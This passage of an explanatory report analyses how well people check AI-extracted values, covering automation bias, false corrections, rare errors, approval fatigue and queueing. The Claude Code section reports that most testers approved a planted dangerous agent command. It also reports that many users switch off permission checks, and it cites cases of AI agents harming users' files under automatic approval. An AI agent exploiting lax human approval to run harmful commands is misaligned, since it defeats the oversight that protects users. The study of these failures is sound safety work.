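There is little published evidence on targets that strict. Jin and colleagues call a single wrongly approved amount or account number a critical error, but the strictest target they report is 5%. On real invoices, their best system could accept 49% of fields at a 10% target and 28% at a 5% target. On Gurram's receipts, the same change cut coverage under the 90% guarantee from 17.1% to 4.7%.

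Strict targets also require much more evidence. Brom and Weigang calculate that promising a 5% error rate with 95% confidence requires at least 58 accepted calibration cases, all correct, and that promising 1% requires at least 298. The same formula gives about 15,000 for 0.02%. To collect that many, the invoice firm would have to check every account number for three weeks without finding an error, and for longer if repeat invoices from the same suppliers tend to be right or wrong together.

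## What people catch when they check extracted values

A threshold sends doubtful fields to a person. The calculations for the invoice firm assumed that this person catches 80% of wrong values and never changes a right value to a wrong one. Real reviewers often do worse. How much worse depends on the kind of error and how well they know the subject.

### Automation bias and anchoring

If the system enters Harbour Paper's total as £1,280 from a smudged scan, automation bias may lead a clerk to approve the value without looking properly, or to read it as £1,200 but decide that the software is probably right.

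Anchoring is the tendency to rely too heavily on the first value one sees, and it doesn't depend on trusting machines. A clerk who has read "1,280" on the screen is more likely to see an 8 in a smudged digit on the page, even if a colleague typed the number. Warning reviewers that the software makes mistakes may reduce automation bias, but it doesn't remove the anchor if they see the suggested value before the page.

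People can also trust a machine too little. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) cites research on algorithm aversion, which found that people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes avoided it even when it outperformed humans overall. A reviewer with this attitude may change correct values.

Survey researchers had studied dependent verification, a similar problem in which someone checks the code already given to a survey answer. Their work suggests that checkers save mental effort, rely on shortcuts such as first impressions, and are easier on a source they like. Beck and colleagues tested whether people who check a machine's suggestions do the same.

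### 2,784 people checking emissions figures

The participants, recruited through the crowdwork site Prolific, looked at tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. A sentence above each table gave a company's emissions for a certain year and category, "according to the AI", and the participant had to mark the value as correct or incorrect. Beck and colleagues had in fact written all the suggestions themselves, modelling the wrong ones on errors that language models had made in the same task.

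All participants saw the same ten tables. The first three suggestions were all correct for half the participants and all wrong for the other half. Only the last seven tables counted towards the results, and four of those had wrong suggestions. Beck and colleagues also required a random half of the participants to type in the correct value whenever they rejected a suggestion. Independently, they offered half of all participants a bonus of £0.75, on top of £1.95 for the task, if they finished among the most accurate 10%.

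How often participants caught an error depended heavily on its type:

| Error in the suggested value | Share of participants who rejected it |
|---|---|
| A digit error | 82% |
| A figure from the wrong cell, for another year or category | about 77% |
| A figure that broke the task's definitions | 31% |

On an invoice, these errors correspond to a misread total, a subtotal entered as the total, and a spending category that breaks the firm's rules. The 80% detection rate assumed for the firm is about right for the first two but far too high for the third. At a 31% detection rate, checking categories would take more time than it saves even if the system got every one wrong, because each check takes half a minute and each error caught saves one minute.

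Every screen showed the definitions at the bottom, so participants didn't have to remember them. But the experiment used only ten tables, and one unusually hard table may partly account for the 31% figure.

Participants also rejected roughly a third of the correct values, based on their overall accuracy of about 67%. This estimate assumes that the four wrong suggestions were one digit error, one wrong year, one wrong category and one broken definition. Most of these rejections probably came from a single table, from the technology company BlackBerry. Recognising that its suggested value was correct required knowing the difference between two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity, and only 21% of participants accepted it. By the same rough estimate, participants rejected about one in ten of the other correct values. Not all of these rejections would have led to false corrections,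 since whoever replaces a rejected value may enter the same one again.

The BlackBerry result also suggests that automation bias was not the main reason people missed broken definitions. Someone who trusted the machine would have accepted the BlackBerry figure. Many participants probably did not understand the rules and guessed, accepting some wrong values and rejecting some correct ones. Beck and colleagues had no comparison group working without suggestions, so they could not measure how much the suggestions misled people.

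### Effort, attitudes and pay

Requiring participants to type in a replacement for any value they marked as incorrect led them to reject fewer suggestions than participants who only had to mark it. They accepted more wrong values but also rejected fewer right ones. Beck and colleagues mention only the first of these effects in their abstract. Overall accuracy was slightly higher with the requirement, at 68% against 66%, but the two groups were about equally accurate after adjustment for age, attitudes and other characteristics.

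People's opinion of AI mattered more. A week before the task, many of the participants had answered a seemingly unrelated survey about AI and automation. Those who viewed AI less favourably missed fewer errors. They also rejected more correct values, but were still more accurate overall. The pattern held after adjusting for demographics and time spent, but experimenters cannot assign attitudes at random, so something else about these people could explain it. The participants who had not taken the survey, more than half of the total, performed much like those who viewed AI favourably.

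The £0.75 bonus had no clear effect. Beck and colleagues suggest that participants may already have been doing their best, or that the bonus was too small or seemed too hard to win. Starting with three wrong or three right suggestions did not noticeably change how much people trusted later ones.

Participants spent an average of 48 seconds on each of the last seven tables. Those who spent the most time on the task missed fewer errors but rejected more correct values. In Lijo's model of checking time, checking longer can only help, so the checking time it gives for a task like this one would be too long.

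### Reviewers who know the subject

Few crowdworkers know how companies account for emissions, so an expert should find broken definitions much more easily. Evidence from medicine suggests that expertise partly protects people against wrong suggestions.

In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation of breast imaging, radiology trainees judged cases with a language model's estimate of cancer risk. The researchers had deliberately made half of the estimates wrong. The trainees chose the right next step for the patient in 84.0% of readings with a correct estimate and 67.3% of readings with a wrong one. Wrong estimates reduced the diagnostic accuracy of junior trainees but not that of advanced trainees.

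The gap of 17 percentage points includes both the harm from wrong estimates and the help from right ones, so it overstates how much the wrong estimates worsened trainees' performance compared with working alone. Each condition had only 150 readings, and the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from 7 to 27 points. A scan reading is also harder to verify than an invoice total, which a clerk can compare with the page.

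### Assisted extraction in medical research

Parikh, Kolla and Beothy (2026), in *Human-AI teaming to improve accuracy and efficiency*, ran a randomized trial of AI assistance in finding cancer patients who could join clinical trials. Trained research staff extracted details such as cancer stage from the records of 355 patients, either alone or with a language model's help. The assisted staff were more accurate, especially on tumour markers, staging and response to treatment, but took just as long. Automation bias still limited their performance on some kinds of information, despite their training.

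Extracting data for an evidence review is closer to filling a database. Researchers collect all the studies on a medical question and copy details such as doses, patient numbers and results into tables. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model*, Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues (2025) compared two methods during six real reviews. Either a version of Anthropic's Claude extracted the data and a person verified it, or people did all the work. Assessors judged the results without knowing which method had produced them.

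Wang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining*, ran a much smaller pilot of LEADS, a language model they had trained on medical studies and reviews. Two researchers each completed 360 extraction tasks, half with LEADS's answers as a reference.

| Study | Accuracy with AI | Accuracy without AI | Effect on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parikh and colleagues, 355 patient records | 76.5% | 71.1% | none (37.4 against 37.8 minutes a record) |
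| Gartlehner and colleagues, 63 medical studies | 91.0% | 89.0% | median saving of 41 minutes a study |
| Wang and colleagues, two researchers | 85% | 80% | 83 against 114 seconds a task |

In all three, people with AI assistance did slightly better than people without it. Even the most accurate unassisted group got 11% of the data wrong, so typing everything by hand does not guarantee a clean database.

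The time saved varied more than the accuracy. The researchers who used LEADS said its answers were imperfect and had to be verified, but helped them find the relevant passage quickly. Without it, they said, they spent much of their time reading the whole paper. In a simulation reported in *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (Babaeipour, Charest and Wright, 2026), 13 clinical research coordinators finished extraction tasks at least 40% faster with AI and found the work less demanding. All three authors work for Banting Health AI, which developed the system.

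Most of the remaining errors in Gartlehner and colleagues' study were omissions. The assisted method found 89.4% of the data it should have, and 99.2% of what it reported was correct. The figures for the human-only method were similar, at 86.5% and 98.9%. Reviewers who verify a list of extracted values are therefore likely to leave gaps in it, as people do when they compile the list themselves.

These accuracy figures measure how many final values are correct, not what share of the model's errors reviewers caught. A final accuracy of 91% could come from a careful reviewer correcting a poor model's output or a careless reviewer approving a good model's output. A firm can tell which happened only if it records the model's values before anyone changes them.

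How well a reviewer appears to perform could depend on the quality of the models' output, which varies widely. Wang-Silvanto, Jajoo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR*, tested extraction software on studies of the cost of pancreatic cancer. On average, 73% of its values were right, 13% were wrong, 8% were missing and 5% were incomplete. The software company Elicit, by contrast, reports 96% accuracy for its own product on details of methods, participants and interventions.

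### Checking a value or extracting it again

Reviewers can avoid being anchored by the machine's answer if they extract the value themselves before seeing it. Teams that write evidence reviews have long worked this way, with two people extracting the same data separately and then resolving their differences. Because they work separately, they can't copy each other's mistakes, though they may still make the same one.

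Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues (2025), in *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction*, propose having one person and an AI tool extract the data, instead of two people. A second person would only settle differences between them. They tested Elicit and ChatGPT on 30 articles that two people had already processed independently. Each tool made 90 extractions. Elicit got 80 completely right, and ChatGPT got 76.

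The two tools made the same mistake on only one of the 90 items. At least one tool was wrong on 20 items, so comparing their outputs could have exposed a problem on 19 of them. Both tools were wrong on four items, which is more than chance would predict, probably because some items were hard. The test compared the tools with finished human work, so it did not measure how well a person would resolve disagreements between the tools.

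Suppose the invoice firm tries this on its 1,000 daily totals, of which the system gets 20 wrong. A clerk who checks the displayed totals misses four of those errors. A second clerk types in every total without seeing the system's value and also gets 2% wrong, and software flags any difference between the two values. If the second clerk's errors are independent of the system's, both will be wrong on the same invoice only about once every two or three days, and the software will still flag that invoice if their values differ.

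In the LEADS pilot, extraction from scratch took 37% longer than extraction with the model's answers. At that ratio, typing would take about 41 seconds where the firm's check takes half a minute. Someone also has to resolve about 40 differences a day, at perhaps a minute each. The table includes this work and the cost of any errors that go undetected.

| Field | Daily minutes, checking the displayed value | Daily minutes, typing it in and comparing |
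|---|---|---|
| Invoice total | 756 | about 750 |
| Supplier's bank account number | 12,516 | about 1,900 |

The methods cost about the same for totals, but independent entry is far cheaper for account numbers because each missed error costs so much. This assumes that whoever settles a difference between the clerk's value and the system's always chooses the right one. The advantage shrinks if a smudge or an unclear rule leads the clerk and the system to the same wrong answer.

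Some research on clinicians working with AI also supports forming one's own view. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* summarises a meta-analysis by Liu and colleagues of 52 health care studies. Clinicians who considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment did better than those who worked in sequence with the AI, one handing over to the other.

A second person who sees the same suggestion adds much less protection. Beck and colleagues point out that annotators who start from the same suggested labels may agree because those labels anchored them. Their agreement then makes the data look better than it is.

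### When review adds errors

In Liu and colleagues' meta-analysis, AI generally helped clinicians, but a clinician and AI together outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected. Human review can even make the machine's output less accurate if the reviewer introduces more errors than they correct.

Let f be the false-correction rate, the share of right values that the reviewer changes to wrong ones. As before, q is the system's error rate and d is the reviewer's detection rate. Without review, the share of wrong values is q. With review, it is

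q(1 − d) + (1 − q)f

The first term is the errors that the reviewer misses, and the second is the errors that the reviewer introduces. Review lowers the number of errors only if this sum is less than q, which means that qd must be greater than (1 − q)f. Rearranging gives

q > f / (d + f)

If the reviewer catches 80% of errors but changes 0.5% of correct values to wrong ones, review reduces errors only when the system's error rate is above about 0.6%. If the reviewer changes 2% of correct values to wrong ones, the threshold rises to about 2.4%, which is higher than the invoice firm's 2% error rate.

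The next table shows the effect on 1,000 values of one field.

| System error rate | Wrong values before review | After review, f = 0.5% | After review, f = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20 | 8.9 | 23.6 |
| 0.5% | 5 | 6.0 | 20.9 |

With a false-correction rate of 2%, the reviewer fixes 16 of the 20 wrong values but makes almost 20 of the 980 right ones wrong. Improving the system makes this worse, because there are fewer errors to fix and slightly more right values to change by mistake. The table is also based on the reviewer still catching 80% of errors when they become rare, which is probably optimistic.

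This changes an earlier conclusion about bank account numbers. When the calculation left out false corrections, checking account numbers was worthwhile even at a system error rate of 0.5%. If the reviewer wrongly changes one correct number in 200, checking raises the number of errors from five a day to six.

To include false corrections in the break-even error rate, suppose that each one costs as much as any other escaped error, c. They add (1 − q)fc to the cost of reviewing a value, so

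break-even q = (r + fc) / [d(c − R) + fc]

where r is the cost of a check and R the cost of a repair. With f at 0.5%, the break-even rate for invoice totals rises from 1.06% to about 1.7%. For account numbers it rises from about 0.02% to about 0.64%, roughly 30 times as high. At today's 2% error rate the firm should still check both fields, but it could stop checking account numbers much earlier than the original formula implied. A clerk comparing eight clearly printed digits may well spoil fewer than one in 200, in which case the break-even rate would be lower.

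Sending only doubtful values to the reviewer reduces the number of errors the reviewer introduces. For example, the 100 totals from poor scans each have a 4.1% chance of being wrong, and the other 900 each have a 0.1% chance. If the reviewer wrongly changes 0.5% of correct values, reviewing the 100 would fix about three errors and add about half an error, while reviewing the 900 would fix less than one and add more than four.

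The same arithmetic applies to the medical tools. At the 4% error rate that Elicit reports, a reviewer who catches 80% of errors improves the data only if they change fewer than 3.3% of the correct values to wrong ones. With the software that Wang-Silvanto and colleagues tested, which failed to give a correct value in 27% of cases, the same reviewer could do this to almost 30% of the correct values and still improve the data slightly.

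It also limits what a firm can conclude about sceptical reviewers. Beck and colleagues' sceptics did well in an experiment where four of the seven scored values were wrong, so objecting was often right. A hypothetical sceptic might correct 80% of wrong values but make 2% of the correct ones wrong, while a more trusting colleague might correct 60% and make 0.2% wrong. If four in seven of 1,000 values were wrong, the sceptic would leave about 123 errors and the colleague about 229. On the firm's invoices, where 2% of values are wrong, the sceptic would leave about 24 and the colleague about 10. Requiring reviewers to type in a correction could also be more useful at the firm than in the experiment, because it discourages them from rejecting correct values.

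The firm can measure false corrections with less work than missed errors, because every false correction is among the values the reviewer changed. At a false-correction rate of 0.5%, the reviewer would change about 21 of the 1,000 totals, and a second person could compare those with the invoices in a few minutes. The four missed errors are among the other 979, which would take much longer to check.

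## Why attention falls in long queues of routine approvals

Participants in Beck and colleagues' experiment checked ten tables each, and four of the seven that counted contained a wrong value. A clerk at the invoice firm would check hundreds of values in a row, 98% of them right, so the clerk would probably catch a smaller share of the errors.

Approval fatigue is the decline in scrutiny when a person has to approve many routine items. The term covers several problems. People's attention fades the longer they watch, they overlook things that rarely appear, and they stop reading prompts they have seen many times. They also have good reason to check less when other work is waiting.

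### Time on task

In 1943 the British Air Force commissioned the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why its radar operators were missing German submarines, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. In his best-known test, people watched a clock hand move in regular steps and reported the occasional double step.

*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the research that followed Mackworth's first results, published in 1948. Mackworth found that people reliably missed more signals after the first half hour. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on their performance could reduce or remove the decline, but urging them to be especially attentive had no effect. The decline usually appears within 20 to 35 minutes, and half of it comes in the first 15 minutes, according to *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task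 Detection*.

Psychologists still disagree about what declines. Since the early 1960s, many have used signal detection theory, which separates an observer's sensitivity (how well they can tell a target from anything else) from their criterion (how much evidence they want before reporting a target). A tired clerk might become worse at telling a smudged 3 from an 8, or might still see the difference but need more evidence before changing the value.

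A review in the 1970s found that a stricter criterion almost always explained at least part of the decline, and often all of it. A 1995 meta-analysis of 138 experimental conditions concluded that sensitivity usually falls too. Klein and Feltmate report that researchers have since challenged this conclusion, partly because observers may stop looking some of the time, which can resemble a loss of sensitivity.

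The distinction matters to the firm because the explanations affect false corrections differently. Suppose a fresh clerk catches 80% of wrong invoice totals and wrongly changes 2% of the right ones. Later in the day, the same clerk catches only 60% of the wrong totals. The table shows the effect on 1,000 totals, 20 of which were wrong before review.

| State of the clerk | Detection rate | False-correction rate | Wrong totals after review |
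|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 80% | 2% | 23.6 |
| Needs more evidence before changing a value | 60% | 0.4% | about 12 |
| Approves a quarter of the totals without looking | 60% | 1.5% | 22.7 |
| Less able to tell right from wrong | 60% | 2% | 27.6 |

The second row assumes that the clerk's evidence for right and wrong values follows two normal curves of equal width, as in the standard version of the theory. The clerk in that row misses twice as many errors as the fresh one but leaves about half as many wrong totals.

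Mackworth's results may not apply fully to invoices. Many laboratory tasks are dull and undemanding, and *Human Cognition Through the Lens of Social Engineering Cyberattacks* leaves open the question of how far their results extend to offices. The signals in these tasks also tend to be brief, and Donald Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection did not decline when the signal stayed in view. An invoice stays on the screen until the clerk acts, so the rarity of errors may matter more than time on task.

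### Rare errors

Error prevalence is the share of items in a review queue that are wrong. People miss a larger share of targets when prevalence is low. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed this in 2005 with an artificial baggage-screening task. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* recounts that reducing the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% raised the miss rate fourfold. Trained radiologists and airport security officers show the effect too.

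People can be more likely to miss a rare kind of target even when they regularly find other kinds. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They found 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A clerk who regularly corrects misread totals might likewise overlook a rare invoice in the wrong currency.

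Researchers have proposed several reasons why people miss rare targets. Sometimes people get into the habit of answering "nothing there" too quickly. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, studied 60 people who searched for targets at 10% or 50% prevalence, and attributed the misses mainly to drifting attention. People may also require stronger evidence before reporting a target when targets are rare. This can be sensible if the aim is to be right as often as possible, because when one item in ten is a target, someone who always answers "no" is right 90% of the time.

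*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) examined whether a group of reviewers can compensate for the effect. The first study reanalysed earlier experiments in which university students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or not. In one experiment, 57 students practised with feedback and then worked without it. After two blocks in which half the cells were cancerous, one group saw 12 blocks of 80 images in which only 10% were. The experimenters told them the percentage before each block. At 10% prevalence, individual students missed an average of 51.1% of the cancerous cells.

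Epping and colleagues then randomly selected seven students' judgments of each image and used the majority answer. Voting reduced errors in most conditions, but at 10% prevalence it increased the miss rate. The miss rate rose as the number of voters increased from one to three, five and seven.

The arithmetic for three voters shows why. Suppose each voter independently has a chance p of recognising a cancerous cell. The majority gets it right if all three voters do, which has a probability of p³, or if exactly two do, which has a probability of 3p²(1 − p). The students recognised 48.9% of the cancerous cells, so the majority's chance is

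0.489³ + 3 × 0.489² × 0.511 = 0.117 + 0.367 = 0.484

With a majority vote of three reviewers, the miss rate rises slightly, from 51.1% to 51.6%. A majority vote catches more errors than a single reviewer when each reviewer catches more than half of them, and fewer when each catches less than half. Three reviewers who each catch 80% of misread totals would catch about 90% by majority vote. But if each catches 31% of values that break a definition, as Beck and colleagues' participants did, the majority would catch only 23%. These estimates assume that reviewers make mistakes independently. In practice, reviewers tend to find the same items hard, so adding voters often helps less than the estimates suggest.

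These students were not experts, and classifying cells is harder than comparing printed digits, so the firm should not assume that its clerks miss half the errors. But a detection rate of 80% is probably too high when errors are rare. At a 2% error rate and half a minute per check, checking totals saves time only if the clerk catches at least 42% of the errors, which is not far below the 49% the students caught at a prevalence five times as high. Checking account numbers would be worthwhile even if the clerk caught only one error in a hundred. Both figures ignore false corrections, which would raise them.

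A more accurate extraction system therefore makes the reviewer's job harder, because errors become rarer. Sending only doubtful fields to review has the opposite effect, because errors are more common among them. A clerk who reviewed only the 100 totals from poor scans, which have a 4.1% error rate, would find errors about eight times as often as one who reviewed all 1,000.

### Familiar prompts

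Habituation is the weakening of a response to something that keeps recurring. A clerk who has clicked "approve" on 500 similar screens may approve the next one before reading it. Much of the recent evidence comes from coding agents, which are AI tools that write software and run commands on a user's computer. Many ask permission before each command, which can mean hundreds of requests in a session.

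The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said that they had become less careful over time, clicked through familiar prompts, and sometimes skipped review altogether when they were short of time. Their accounts suggest that habit and time pressure together weaken review, but don't measure how many mistakes got through.

Some users stop reviewing entirely. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about AI agents and users' files and found that problems with human review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt did not make clear what the user was approving. A request to run a script called "setup.py", for example, looks routine but doesn't show what the script will do. Similarly, a reviewer can't check an extracted total if the approval screen doesn't show the invoice.

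### An experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a much larger test of approval prompts. Claude Code is the company's coding agent. In auto mode, a model checks each command and blocks those that look dangerous, so the user no longer has to approve every one.

Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research firm. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and approved or refused an agent's commands. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study measured their response to this prompt. The dangerous command never ran, so approving the prompt did no harm.

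Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The automated check blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. These totals and two other figures in the post are enough to calculate how often the testers and the check agreed.

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the tester and the automated check would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), an improvement of less than one percentage point over the check alone. The testers caught only 5% of the commands that the check missed, compared with 13.6% overall, so they were a poor backup for it.

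Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's rate stayed the same. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people at different stages, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been quicker to click from the start. They had also been working longer and had seen a long run of safe commands, so the fall could come from habituation, time on task, rarity or a mixture of these.

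Fatigue cannot explain most of the misses, because five in six testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session. Some may not have understood the command, and others may not have worried about a computer that wasn't theirs. People protecting their own files would probably do better, although they would also be thinking about other work.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result. It published the study a week before making auto mode the default for many customers, and an agent that interrupts people less can do more work for them. In the post, Anthropic doesn't report how often the check blocked harmless commands in the experiment, which matters because a check that blocked every command would have caught all 1,053 dangerous ones. Willison (2026), a software developer commenting on the post in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agrees that constant approval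 requests don't keep people safe, but points out that the check still let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, using a model to grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is consistent with the experiment, but users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have been doing different work.

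The invoice firm should not use the 13.6% figure as a detection rate in its calculations. A clerk can compare a total with the page instead of having to predict what a command will do, and checking is the clerk's main job, whereas a programmer is trying to get something else done. The clerk's task is harder in one respect, because a dangerous command can look alarming but a wrong total of £1,280 looks just like a right one. The decline over a long run of approvals is more likely to carry over to extracted fields than the exact percentages are, but the experiment does not show how large it would be.

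### What an approval rate can tell the firm

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic says this suggests many of them are clicking reflexively, but adds that most of the commands are probably safe. The approval rate alone can't show whether people are paying attention, because a careful reviewer would also approve nearly all the commands if nearly all of them were safe.

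The table shows five clerks who each review 1,000 values, 20 of them wrong.

| Clerk | Wrong values caught | Right values changed | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 20 | 0 | 98.0% |
| Catches 80% of errors | 16 | 0 | 98.4% |
| Catches 40% of errors | 8 | 0 | 99.2% |
| Rejects 2% of values at random | 0.4 on average | 19.6 on average | 98.0% |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 100% |

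The clerk who reviews perfectly and the one who rejects at random have the same approval rate, so a manager who set a target of 98% could not tell them apart. A manager who praised low approval rates would encourage clerks to change correct values. To measure attention, the firm has to know which values were wrong, as Anthropic did in its experiment.

Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes. A plan covers a whole piece of work, so it gives users much more to disagree with than a single command does. The gap between 39% and 3% is consistent with the idea that people stop reading routine prompts, but it would also appear if the plans needed more changes.

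People's settings are better evidence that many don't want to review each command. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. By June 2026, almost half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing some commands to run without approval. Anthropic found that most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything, though some may be sensible ways to avoid reviewing safe commands.

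Fatigue also makes past approvals less reliable as correct answers for setting thresholds. As *Let the Agent Do It?* argues, repeated approval can reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving rather than growing trust.

### Why a rational reviewer checks less when the queue grows

Even a reviewer whose attention never faded would have reason to check less in a busy period. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026) show this with a mathematical model in *Queue & AI*. Tasks arrive at random, an AI system drafts each one, and a human team reviews the drafts. An error that escapes review may come back to the same team as extra work.

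A standard result from queueing theory gives the average time that a task waits before anyone starts on it:

wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + v)/2 × m

Here ρ is the share of the team's time in use, m is the average human time per task, including any later rework, and v measures how much that time varies from task to task (its variance divided by m²). The first factor rises from 1 when the team is busy half the time to 4 at 80%, 9 at 90% and 19 at 95%.

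Variation matters because one long job delays everything behind it. Suppose a clerk spends half a minute on each invoice total and misses 4 errors in 1,000, and each miss later takes up 60 minutes of the same clerk's time. The average time per total is 0.74 minutes, but v, the variance divided by the square of the mean, is about 26. If the clerk is busy 80% of the time, a total waits about 40 minutes on average. If every total took exactly 0.74 minutes, the average wait would be about a minute and a half.

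AI can save time on the average task and still make people wait longer. In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's examples, AI cuts the average human time per task from 60 minutes to 51 but makes that time much more variable. If a task arrives every two hours on average, the wait rises from 33 minutes to 42. In this example, AI shortens the wait only if the team would otherwise be busy more than about 76% of the time.

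The reviewer then has to decide which drafts to check. The rule is Lijo's, with a price attached to the reviewer's time. Let θ be the cost of an hour of that time, including the delay to everyone waiting, K the expected loss from an escaped error, and κ, as before, the average time needed to find an error. The break-even chance of error is then

θκ/K

A longer queue raises θ, so the reviewer skips more drafts and spends less time on the rest.

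The value of the reviewer's time also depends on the reviewer's own decisions, because checking one draft delays the others. Bartolucci and Vivo solve for the value that is consistent with those decisions. They compare an ordinary mix of drafts with one that has a larger share of risky drafts. Both mixes arrive at the same rate, but the riskier one needs more checking and rework, so the queue gets longer. The checking times below come from their formula.

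| | Ordinary mix | Riskier mix |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait | 45 minutes | 106 minutes |
| Chance of error above which the reviewer checks | 10.6% | 32.9% |
| Time spent on a draft with a 20% chance of error | 19 minutes | none |
| Time spent on a draft with a 50% chance of error | 46 minutes | 13 minutes |

Because the reviewer stops checking at the break-even rate, a draft they have checked still has a 10.6% chance of containing an error in the ordinary mix and a 32.9% chance in the riskier mix. The same draft gets less scrutiny when risky drafts are more common. This could happen at an invoice firm at the end of the financial year, when unusual invoices and urgent deadlines coincide.

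Suppose a backlog at the firm makes each minute of a clerk's time three times as valuable. The break-even error rate for totals rises from about 1.06% to just over 3%, so at the current 2% error rate the clerk should stop checking them. For account numbers it rises only from about 0.02% to 0.06%, so the clerk should keep checking those without hurrying.

Bartolucci and Vivo did not test their model on real reviewers. They assume that a reviewer can judge a draft's risk at a glance and considers all the harm an error would cause. The model shows that reviewers can check less without a lapse of attention. In that case, telling them to concentrate will not help while the queue stays the same.

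### Batch denials at Cigna

In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had been rejecting claims in batches. A system called PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis, compared the diagnosis on each claim with a list of conditions for which Cigna would pay for the test or treatment being claimed. If the diagnosis wasn't on the list, the claim went to a Cigna doctor for denial.

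According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At half a minute per claim, the time the invoice firm allows for checking one field, the work would have taken 2,500 hours. One former Cigna doctor said that signing off 50 claims took ten seconds. Former employees said the doctors did not see patients' records.

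One of the rejected claims was for a $350 vitamin D test, which had confirmed the patient's deficiency. Another Cigna doctor upheld the denial on appeal. An independent reviewer overturned it seven months after the test, and Cigna paid. Cigna had estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial, so appeals would reveal few wrong decisions. ProPublica did not establish how many of the 300,000 denials were wrong.

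Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It said that the system sped up payment for routine tests, and that nobody was refused care because the reviews took place after treatment. In its answer to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) also denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna says that the 1.2-second figure is inaccurate, and that its doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial.

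If ProPublica's account is right, fatigue was not the main problem, because even a fully alert doctor could not have read a claim and a coverage policy in 1.2 seconds. The former executive who developed the system said that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims, and that manual review would have meant hiring many more doctors. Recording the time spent on each item can reveal reviews that were too short to have worked, which an approval rate cannot do, although a longer time would not prove that the reviewer had read anything.

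Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected their direct claim for unpaid benefits. It also dismissed the other claims of three of the six plaintiffs, because Cigna provided evidence that PxDx never handled their cases and they offered none in reply. The court allowed the remaining claims to proceed under federal law on benefit plans and California's unfair competition law. Taking the plaintiffs' allegations as true, as it had to at that stage, the court observed that a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a request cannot oversee the algorithm.

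The case had not reached trial by August 2026. In their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides said that Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. They proposed March 2027 as the deadline for their arguments on whether the case could also proceed on behalf of other patients. A similar lawsuit over PxDx was under way in Connecticut.

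## Ways to arrange review so that errors are still found

Reviewers who see almost nothing but correct values tend to miss the wrong ones, so a firm can sometimes catch more errors by reviewing fewer fields. Suppose the invoice firm sorts its 10,000 daily fields by confidence score, and the 1,000 least certain contain 150 of the 200 errors. If a clerk reviews only those 1,000, 15% of the fields in the queue are wrong, compared with 2% if the clerk reviews all 10,000. If the clerk catches 80% of errors when 15% of fields are wrong but only 40% when 2% are, reviewing the 1,000 fields catches 120 errors and reviewing all 10,000 catches 80. Both detection rates are invented, but the experiments on rare targets also found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rarer.

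| | Review the 1,000 least certain | Review all 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong values in the queue | 150 | 200 |
| Errors caught | 120 | 80 |
| Errors the clerk sees but misses | 30 | 120 |
| Errors nobody sees | 50 | 0 |
| Time, at half a minute a field | 500 minutes | 5,000 minutes |

The result depends on how well the score ranks fields and how steeply detection falls when errors are rare. If the short queue held only 100 of the errors, the clerk would catch 80 with either queue. If the clerk caught 80% of errors in both queues, they would catch 160 by reviewing everything, 40 more than with the short queue, but each of those 40 would take almost two hours of extra work.

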